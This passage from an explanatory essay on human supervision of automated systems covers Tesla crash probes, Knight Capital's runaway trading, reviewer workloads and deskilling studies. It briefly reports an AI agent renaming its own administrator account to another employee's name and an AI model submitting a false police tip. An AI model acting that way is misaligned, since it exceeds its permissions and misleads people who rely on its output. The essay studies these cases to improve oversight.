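In some of the other Autopilot crashes, drivers had far less time to intervene. On wet or slippery roads, the car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. In another group, drivers appear to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on, so they would first have had to notice that they were steering. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within 5 seconds.

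Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

### Full Self-Driving warnings that came too late

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the newer software, which relies on cameras alone, concerns a different kind of failure. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected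 it.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to assess whether FSD can warn drivers "with sufficient time to respond". Tesla had developed an update to the detection software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

In many Autopilot crashes *H* was long, but the driver did not notice the hazard in time. Getting the driver to look at the road would probably have prevented the crash. In the FSD crashes, the warning came when *H* had nearly run out. A driver who depended on that warning could not have stopped, however alert they were, so better eye monitoring would not have helped. Those drivers needed an earlier warning, or a car that slows down when its cameras no longer work well enough.

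Tesla could object that the warning was not the first sign of trouble, because a driver who is watching the road, as Level 2 requires, can see low sun or a cloud of dust. NHTSA has not said how long the hazards were visible in the nine crashes, so some of these drivers may have had several seconds too. But a driver who notices the glare cannot tell how badly it affects the cameras, and has little reason to intervene while the car seems to be driving normally. In thick dust or fog, the driver may not see the vehicle ahead any sooner than the cameras detect it.

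NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers did not know they had to intervene. The agency asked Tesla for almost exactly the quantities that make up a time margin: the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the software recognises it, from detection to the first alert, and from the alert to when the software hands over control. It also asked how long before impact the last warning came in each crash.

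Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as NHTSA's last investigative step. NHTSA's letter to Tesla also demanded everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the questions, including the one about individual crashes, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA* (2026) reported further deaths, based on federal filings. Redactions limit what the public can learn from such records, and whether a driver had time to act is the kind of detail that matters most here.

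### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software that trades shares can do damage much faster than a car. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, took on positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

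Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code, called Power Peg, had once done this job, and a counter stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On seven servers the switch started the new function, and on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

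The first signs came well before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server sent orders for shares that customers had already received. It and later the other servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

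At the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

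Knight's staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so new customer orders started it there too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC's order gives no separate time for the diagnosis, but Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

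Most of the delay came from *u*, the time needed to understand the failure. Someone with authority to disconnect the router could have done so first and looked for the cause afterwards. If the trades had come at an even rate, disconnecting it after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technologists no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

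Whether Knight had time to intervene depends on which sign counts as the first warning. Staff who read and understood the 8:01 e-mail would have had 89 minutes before the market opened. After it opened, the first losses came too fast for any person to prevent, though a person could have stopped most of the later ones. An automatic cut-off at the account's limit would still have worked after the opening. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

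### Volume as a form of speed

A machine can also outpace its supervisor when no single action is fast. Suppose a reviewer needs 3 minutes to check each item of an AI agent's work, and so can check 20 an hour. If the agent produces 100 an hour without waiting for review, 80 unread items have piled up after the first hour. The reviewer won't reach the last of them for about 4 hours, and that delay counts toward *n*, the time before the supervisor notices a problem. By the end of an eight-hour day, the backlog would take 32 hours to review.

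To keep up, the reviewer could spend 36 seconds on each item, a fifth of the time a proper check needs, or check one item in five at random and miss at least 80% of the errors. Adding four more reviewers would solve the problem, but the cost may cancel out the agent's savings. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study had 20 minutes to check exam marking that would have taken just over 4 hours at 3 minutes an answer.

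Three minutes may be optimistic for agents that work on long tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They excluded logs longer than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At 240 words a minute, a person would need more than 2 hours to read a log of that length.

In one reported run, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it changed the name on its own administrator account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. Checking each of them for 3 minutes would take almost 5 hours. But only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything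 outside the agent's own records, and a reviewer could have checked those two actions in 6 minutes.

In the 95 runs, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further two-thirds of the run. Someone following the work would often have had plenty of time to catch the error. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. These figures are only a rough guide to the time a human supervisor would have, because the researchers studied only failures, most of them from teams of agents answering test questions, and used an AI model to read and classify the logs.

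When nobody is following the work, even a simple error can go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October. The tip was marked as spam, so the delay seems to have done little harm. If detectives had acted on it, two months would have been far too long, but a person reading the tip before it was sent might have stopped it in a minute.

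### What lengthens the time margin

A supervisor has a good chance of having enough time to intervene when a hazard is in plain view for many seconds, when an error takes most of a run to cause harm, or when the machine waits for approval. At motorway speed, a skid on a wet road or a warning 1 second before impact does not leave enough time. Training cannot change that, but designers can often change the conditions that leave so little time.

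Systems can give people more time to intervene by warning them earlier. This helps only if someone receives the warning and knows what it means, which was not true of Knight's e-mails. A car could warn the driver when glare starts to degrade its cameras instead of when they can no longer detect the road. But Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve with more notice only up to a point and then get worse, partly because drivers mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

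Slowing a machine down can give people disproportionately more time to intervene. At 20 metres a second instead of 30, a car takes 7.5 seconds to cover the 150 metres to the lorry, and braking uses up 1.4 of them. Cutting the speed by a third therefore more than doubles the time the driver has to reach the pedal, from 2.9 seconds to 6.1. A reviewer who needs 3 minutes for each action could keep up with an agent limited to 20 actions an hour, though the agent's owner would lose much of the benefit of its speed.

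Reversible steps delay the point at which harm becomes permanent. If an e-mail sits in an outbox for an hour, the supervisor has an hour to stop it. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent in the simulated company would also have left the account named "Alex Turner". With some current tools, a restored agent can send a payment a second time. When an agent cannot reverse an action, it has to wait for permission before acting so that the supervisor has time to intervene.

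## Does higher reliability make supervision worse?

Having time to intervene doesn't help a supervisor who has stopped checking. Many of the Autopilot drivers who crashed had several seconds to intervene and hardly used them. Reliability itself may cause this inattention. As the failure rate, *f*, falls, the share of failures that supervisors miss, *m*, may rise enough to keep the rate of missed failures, *R* = *f* × *m*, from falling.

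There is good evidence that people check a system less when it is reliable, but the evidence is thinner on whether they cut back enough to cancel out the benefit of higher reliability.

### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effect of complacency on performance. Until then, the term had been used mostly by accident investigators. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants tracked a moving target by hand, managed the fuel, and were responsible for a set of gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine also watched the gauges and usually dealt with any problems, but participants were supposed to step in when it failed to.

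The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. In each ten-minute block, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions when reliability was high and 9 when it was low.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine never changed noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine kept changing.

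This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the two kinds of routine were equally reliable on average over the session. It therefore shows the effect of a steady record more directly than the effect of a good one, though it is often quoted as proof that reliable machines make people careless. Real products tend to be both reliable and steady, like a car that stops at every crossing for a year. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the design with an eye tracker and again found that people caught fewer failures when reliability stayed high.

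A bigger worry is how often the laboratory routine failed. Even at the high setting, it missed a malfunction every five minutes, or 12 an hour. An aircraft system that fails once in ten million hours does so 120 million times less often. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came a little closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, near the beginning or the end. Fewer people noticed the late failure. Half an hour is still very short compared with a pilot's career, and it is hard to see how anyone could run the experiment at the real failure rate.

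Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to watch the gauges. These people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey drew on this contrast when they linked complacency to competing tasks.

A driver whose only official task is to watch the road can still supervise poorly. Drivers often take on competing tasks, such as using a phone or having a conversation, and even a person with only one task can suffer the vigilance decrement.

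However, boredom may not be the link between reliability and poor checking. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) found that the automation's reliability did not affect how much people's minds wandered. Reliability may instead affect how often supervisors decide to check the system.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove anyone was complacent. A person with several jobs cannot watch everything at once, so even someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as they should will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Proving complacency would require showing that the supervisor looked less often than an ideal supervisor would have.

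A simple model shows what the ideal depends on. Suppose a failure can be corrected for *w* hours after it begins, and correcting it saves a loss of *L*. Suppose also that each glance at the instrument has a cost, *c*, because it takes attention away from other work. If the system fails *f* times an hour and the glances are at least *w* hours apart, each glance catches *f* × *w* failures on average. A glance is then worth making only if

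*f* × *w* × *L* > *c*.

When engineers make the system ten times more reliable, each glance is worth a tenth as much but takes just as much attention from other work (*c*). At some point a sensible person stops looking. The model also fits what happened when people had only the gauges to watch. They had no other work to neglect, so *c* was close to zero and it made sense to keep looking however reliable the routine was.

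Real supervisors may do worse than the model assumes, for two reasons. First, a driver glancing at a phone may not fully count the harm a crash would do to other people. Second, supervisors have to estimate *f* from a record with hardly any failures, and they may not keep the estimate up to date. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that people with a heavy workload may stop tracking a system's performance and rely on what they decided earlier. This is a conjecture, because participants in the experiment had only one task, classifying vessels. If it is right, a busy supervisor could keep trusting a system for some time after a software update made it worse.

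Parasuraman and Manzey's model of attention is consistent with the supervisor's neglect being either rational or careless. Someone harmed by the system is no better off if the neglect was rational, since *m* rises either way. The distinction matters more to an employer, because telling staff to be less careless will achieve little if they are not being careless.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when there is no machine to trust. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists search for targets that are almost never there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search images somewhat like those screeners see. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after a long run of correct "no" answers, people give up each search sooner.

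Some of these misses might occur because an observer who has pressed "no" a hundred times presses it again and sees the target a moment too late. This explanation fits the results of a later experiment less well. Observers watched short dashboard-camera clips and reported whether they saw a hazard. They missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. The difference remained when observers could correct their answers, and it grew as the researchers made hazards rarer, down to 1% of clips. Warning people about the effect did little to prevent it.

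*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024) reports that viewers missed fewer of the hazards that people rated as more dangerous, but that rarity made even these easier to miss.

Trained people watching real instruments seem to show a similar effect. In one flight-deck simulation, pilots diagnosed failures more accurately when 75% of the test trials contained a failure than when 25% did, and the level of automation made no significant difference.

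These findings matter for supervision because failures become rarer as a machine improves. Even a supervisor who never came to trust the machine would be looking for failures that hardly ever happen, and would miss a larger share of them.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

Monitoring gauges and screening luggage are quite different from the work people now do with AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. One said of their own checking, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it".

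The researchers then tested 36 programmers, most of whom rated themselves intermediate in Python. Each programmer completed six short tasks with a coding agent that made its changes directly in the file. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On another two it was wrong and failed the built-in tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. On the remaining two it was wrong but passed the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues call these errors silent defects. They had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, and varied the order of the tasks.

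The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were about as confident overall as when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond running the compulsory tests, but much of it could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

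In 40 cases the programmers checked something specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In 5 of the 35 they did not realise what the evidence meant, and in another 4 they saw the problem but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and 2 other defects were fixed by less direct routes. Anyone who judged these programmers by whether they had checked the code would have thought that supervision was working well.

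The programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. They also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rates did not reliably predict who would succeed.

A long run of good performance can't explain any of this, because the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six tasks. The order of the tasks does bear on reliability. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A single success seems to have undone the effect of the failure.

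Dissanayake and colleagues describe this finding as suggestive, and there are good reasons not to rely on it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the 24 from twelve. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, although the difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the defects. Their overall comparison found no effect, with programmers fixing 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks and 40% of those that came after it.

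The 9% is also lower than their explanation implies. If a failure makes people alert and a success returns them to normal, they should do about as well after the success as they did before the failure, roughly 39%. For the result to be real, one correct answer would have to leave people much less watchful than they were at the start. Chance, or something about those six people, seems at least as likely.

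The programmers fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The programmers did not check more often after that, but their checks were more likely to lead them to the defect. They had also had more practice by then, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the feedback.

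### The arithmetic of missed failures

Suppose a car's software fails ten times per million miles and its drivers catch 80% of the failures. The makers then improve the software twice, and each time the drivers become less watchful. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Failures per million miles (*f*) | Share the drivers catch | Missed failures per million miles (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 |
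| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 |

The first improvement makes the car slightly more dangerous because, although the software fails half as often, drivers miss 50% of the failures instead of 20%. After the next improvement, the drivers are almost useless as a backup, but the car is safer than it has ever been.

In the last row it hardly matters what the drivers do. If they caught nothing at all, there would be 0.5 missed failures per million miles, which is still only a quarter of the original 2. This holds in general. Write *f*₁ and *m*₁ for the old system's failure rate and the share of failures its supervisors missed, and *f*₂ and *m*₂ for the new system's. Since *m*₂ is at most 1, it follows that

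if *f*₂ < *f*₁ × *m*₁, then *f*₂ × *m*₂ < *f*₁ × *m*₁.

If a new system fails less often than people missed failures of the old one, it is safer than the old one even if no one supervises it. To apply this rule, a regulator needs to know how well people supervised the old system, but not how well they will supervise the new one.

Above that threshold, the supervisors still matter. To keep missed failures below the original 2 per million miles, drivers would have to catch more than 60% of the failures in a car that fails five times per million miles, and more than a third in one that fails three times. For this hypothetical car, the dangerous middle range described in work on the control problem is between two and ten failures per million miles.

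The width of the range depends on how well people supervised the old system. Drivers who caught 80% of failures missed a fifth of them, so the failure rate has to fall to a fifth of its old level before the new system is as safe unwatched as the old one was watched. If pilots catch 99% of an autopilot's failures, the rate has to fall to a hundredth. Improving a system that people supervise well is therefore riskier than improving one they supervise badly. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed 61% of the silent defects, so an agent that produced such defects half as often would leave fewer of them in the finished code, even if nobody read it.

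### What the rule assumes

The rule counts failures, so it works only if the new system's failures are on average no more severe than the old one's. Developers tend to fix common failures first, and the remaining ones may be stranger and worse. If the improved car fails once per million miles and nobody catches it, but each failure does three times as much damage as before, total harm rises from 2 units to 3. A regulator who suspects this should multiply each side of the comparison by the average harm of a missed failure.

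The new failures must also be no harder to recover from. If drivers of the improved car have stopped watching the road altogether, they can't even brake late to soften a collision, so each missed failure does more harm than before.

The rule compares rates, so the total number of accidents can still rise if people use the better system for many more miles. Applying the rule also requires knowing the new failure rate, which is difficult when failures are rare. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, a maker would need to test the system for about 1.5 million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2 per million miles. Any failure during testing would increase the distance needed.

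### How far the share of misses rises

The middle row of the table applies only if the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the search experiments, it grew by a much smaller factor. If half of 1,000 images contain a target, observers who miss 7% of targets will miss 35. If only 1% contain a target, observers who miss 30% will miss 3. Their miss rate is about four times as high, but they miss less than a tenth as many targets.

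But those researchers made targets 50 times rarer in one step, and few software updates improve a product that much. In the flight simulator experiment, people's attention dropped even though the routine was no more reliable on average. Participants missed 18% of failures when its reliability changed and 67% when its reliability was constant. If a modest improvement made a system's behaviour that much steadier, it could easily do more harm than good.

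Large improvements in reliability therefore look safe on this evidence, and small ones look uncertain. This would be easier to settle if companies published how often their products fail and how often users catch the failures. If a carmaker released both figures for two successive versions of its software, we would learn more about the middle row than we would from more simulator testing.

### Loss of skill

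Reliability can also make attentive supervisors less capable, because they lose practice, as Bainbridge described. They need that practice to check the system's work as well as to take over from it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience using AI agents made no difference. If using agents reduces people's programming skill, it will also reduce their ability to supervise those agents.

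The most discussed evidence that this happens comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

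In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without the tool, or 22.4%. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors missed adenomas in about six patients per hundred in whom they would previously have found them.

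Omer Ahmad of University College London called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, in a comment quoted by Scimex. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence that AI use weakens doctors' unaided performance.

The patients in the two periods may have differed, though. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The clinics used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists, and their examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that might have changed.

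In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Doctors in a busier clinic might rush the withdrawal. Zhou also notes that the overall detection rate without AI was 25.7%, well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American clinics.

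Other details in the paper also weaken the case a little. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those clinics' early results had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Even if the drop was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that detection changed over those months for reasons unrelated to AI, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. That is reasonable, but it counts just as much against the idea that AI eroded those skills within three months. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Their explanation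 sounds more like complacency that persists when the AI is off than a loss of skill.

In a published letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to other things, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. But detection without the tool is one of those abilities, and it seems to have declined. In a reply, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

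A Norwegian trial has since looked for a lasting effect and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure does not require a laboratory test.

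| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and this was the only significant change. From the first phase to the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the tool is gone. If it fades without retraining, that would be another sign that the Polish doctors' habits had changed but their skills were intact. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses, however. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer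 examinations in the last phase. The trial also ran for several years, so their growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

Neither study provides much evidence about the next generation, which worried Bainbridge more. The Polish doctors had decades of unaided practice behind them, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they began.

The threshold rule holds even if supervisors miss every failure, so loss of skill does not directly invalidate it. But recovery takes skill, so losing it can make failures harder to recover from, which the rule assumes does not happen. *R* also counts only what goes wrong while the system is running, so the rule omits the worse work that people who have lost skill will do when it is off. A clinic would have to weigh that loss against any benefit from the tool when it is on. In the Polish clinics, it is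 not clear that the tool had any benefit. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI running, compared with 28.4% before they had it, a difference small enough to be chance.

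## Can design and training keep supervisors effective?

Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the failure of oversight on choices that developers and employers could change. Most proposed changes target one or two of the four difficulties that Bainbridge's successors identified: capacity, attention, attitude and loss of skill.

A good test of a remedy would measure *m*, the share of failures that supervisors miss. Researchers often measure something easier, such as whether drivers look at the road or how fast they respond to a chime. Such activity may be necessary, but it is not enough. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly always did some extra checking and still missed most of the silent defects.

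### Cameras that watch the driver

One remedy for wandering attention is driver monitoring, in which the car estimates whether the driver is supervising it and warns them if not. The car can measure the small turning force (torque) that a hand exerts on the wheel, or track the driver's eyes with a cabin camera. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, rates carmakers' safeguards and expects a car to check both eyes and hands. For a good rating, the warnings must also come in several forms and grow more insistent, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

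Drivers need reminding to pay attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes people who spent a month driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Signs that their attention had lapsed were more than twice as common at the end of the month as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

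Warnings change this behaviour, though not always as their designers intend. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while researchers recorded what they did around each attention reminder. If a driver ignored the reminders, they became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot. The drivers learned to respond sooner, so fewer warnings escalated in the second half of the month. But they also learned when they could ignore the road without setting off a warning. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning stopped. Short lapses are probably safer than long ones, but at some point they become so frequent that the attention between them adds little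 safety.

In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2,740,642 Model 3 and Model Y cars in China because regulators found that the cars' attention check, which measured torque on the steering wheel, did not adequately warn drivers who looked away from the road (Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026)). Tesla's remedy was a software update that adds the cabin camera to the torque check. Tesla had already started using the camera in China that year for its more advanced Assisted Driving, and within weeks some drivers were fooling it with $20 plastic doll heads mounted near the mirror. One owner reportedly used a figurine to drive for 30 minutes while eating sunflower seeds.

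In 2025 China's market regulator and industry ministry drew up a notice on connected cars. Under the notice, if a driver lets go of the wheel or falls asleep, the car should respond with measures such as a spoken warning, a vibrating wheel, a lower speed limit, pulling over or disabling the assistance. Carmakers must not let users turn the monitoring off. Slowing down and pulling over are automatic safeguards rather than warnings, since they limit the harm even if the driver never wakes up.

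Monitoring's effect on crashes is harder to measure. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2024 that there was "little evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer, but he was judging automation and its safeguards together. Tesla's American recall of December 2023, which strengthened Autopilot's warnings, covered 2,031,220 cars, and 2,007,492 had the remedy by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure, almost 99%, shows how many cars received the new software, not whether their drivers now watch the road. A carmaker could measure the effect on crashes better by sending out such an update in random order and comparing the crash rates of cars that had it with those of cars still waiting.

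### Steering together or taking turns

Another way to hold a driver's attention is to give them something to do. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, distinguish traded control from shared control. In traded control, the person and the machine do the same job at different times, as when a driver hands the steering to Autopilot, watches it, and sometimes takes it back. In shared control, both do the job at once. For example, a motor might gently turn the steering wheel towards the path calculated by the software, while the driver holds the wheel and can push against it.

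Shared control could lengthen the time margin. If the software starts to steer towards a barrier, the driver may feel the wheel pull the wrong way before the car has moved far, and their hands are already on the wheel to resist. Shared control should also help drivers keep their skills, because they never stop steering.

The three researchers disagreed about whether shared control is the best use of automation. One of them argues in their paper that it could solve most of the known problems of automation. Another replies that traded control, which includes automatic emergency braking, is a more promising way to make roads safer. De Winter had earlier judged that shared control improves performance only slightly over manual driving. Abbink answered that its purpose is to keep people ready to catch the automation's errors. They found only a few experiments that compared the two directly. They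 eventually agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

That compromise doesn't solve the problem of attention on an empty motorway, where driving is about as simple as it gets and a supervisor's mind is most likely to wander. If traded control is best there, something else has to keep the driver attentive. De Winter and colleagues report that automation sometimes improves drivers' awareness of the road by freeing them from other work, but this tends to happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive.

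Some Level 2 cars let the driver make small steering corrections within the lane without switching off the automation, unlike the version of Autopilot that NHTSA criticised. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were less inclined to drive hands-free than other owners, by 40% to 48%. Most drivers believed their car worked this way whether or not it did, so the difference probably doesn't come from knowing about the design. It could come from the experience of steering with the car, or from differences between the people who buy each brand. The survey did not test whether drivers would notice a failure.

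### Passing tasks back and forth

Some researchers who study the control problem would rather not make anyone watch a reliable machine. They want a division of work that is complementary and dynamic. The complementary part is the split described earlier between the automatic passport gate and the border officers. In the dynamic part, control of work that both people and machines can do passes back and forth, as when a driver switches off cruise control and manages the speed for a while. This keeps people practising, which addresses the loss of skill.

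These writers add that the person and the machine must be almost equally good at any task they exchange. Otherwise, the work gets worse whenever the weaker one takes over. This limits the idea, since supervisors most need the practice when the machine is much better than they are.

Systems that transfer control between people and automation also need a rule for when to do it. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes three possible triggers: a critical event, a drop in performance below a set level, and a physiological sign that might indicate overload. The transfers are meant to keep the workload moderate and help people understand the situation. Returning a task to a person at a quiet moment fits this purpose well, but returning it because of a critical event could recreate the sudden takeover that the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

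The work on the control problem recommends dynamic division but does not test it. The Polish colonoscopy clinics unintentionally did something similar by using the AI only on some days. Their doctors' unaided detection still fell. The cause is uncertain, but the result gives no support to the idea that alternating is enough to maintain people's performance.

### Confidence scores, explanations and alarms

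A supervisor who cannot follow a machine's reasoning could still supervise it well if the machine indicated where it was likely to be wrong. The EDPS recommends that systems display confidence scores for this reason. A reviewer with 100 decisions to check could then spend most of the day on the 20 with the lowest scores. This addresses the problem of capacity only if mistakes get lower scores than correct answers. Otherwise, the scores will not direct the reviewer to the mistakes.

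Accuracy alone does not determine how much work a system makes for its supervisor. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks. One possible reason is that the second system gave better clues about which answers to doubt.

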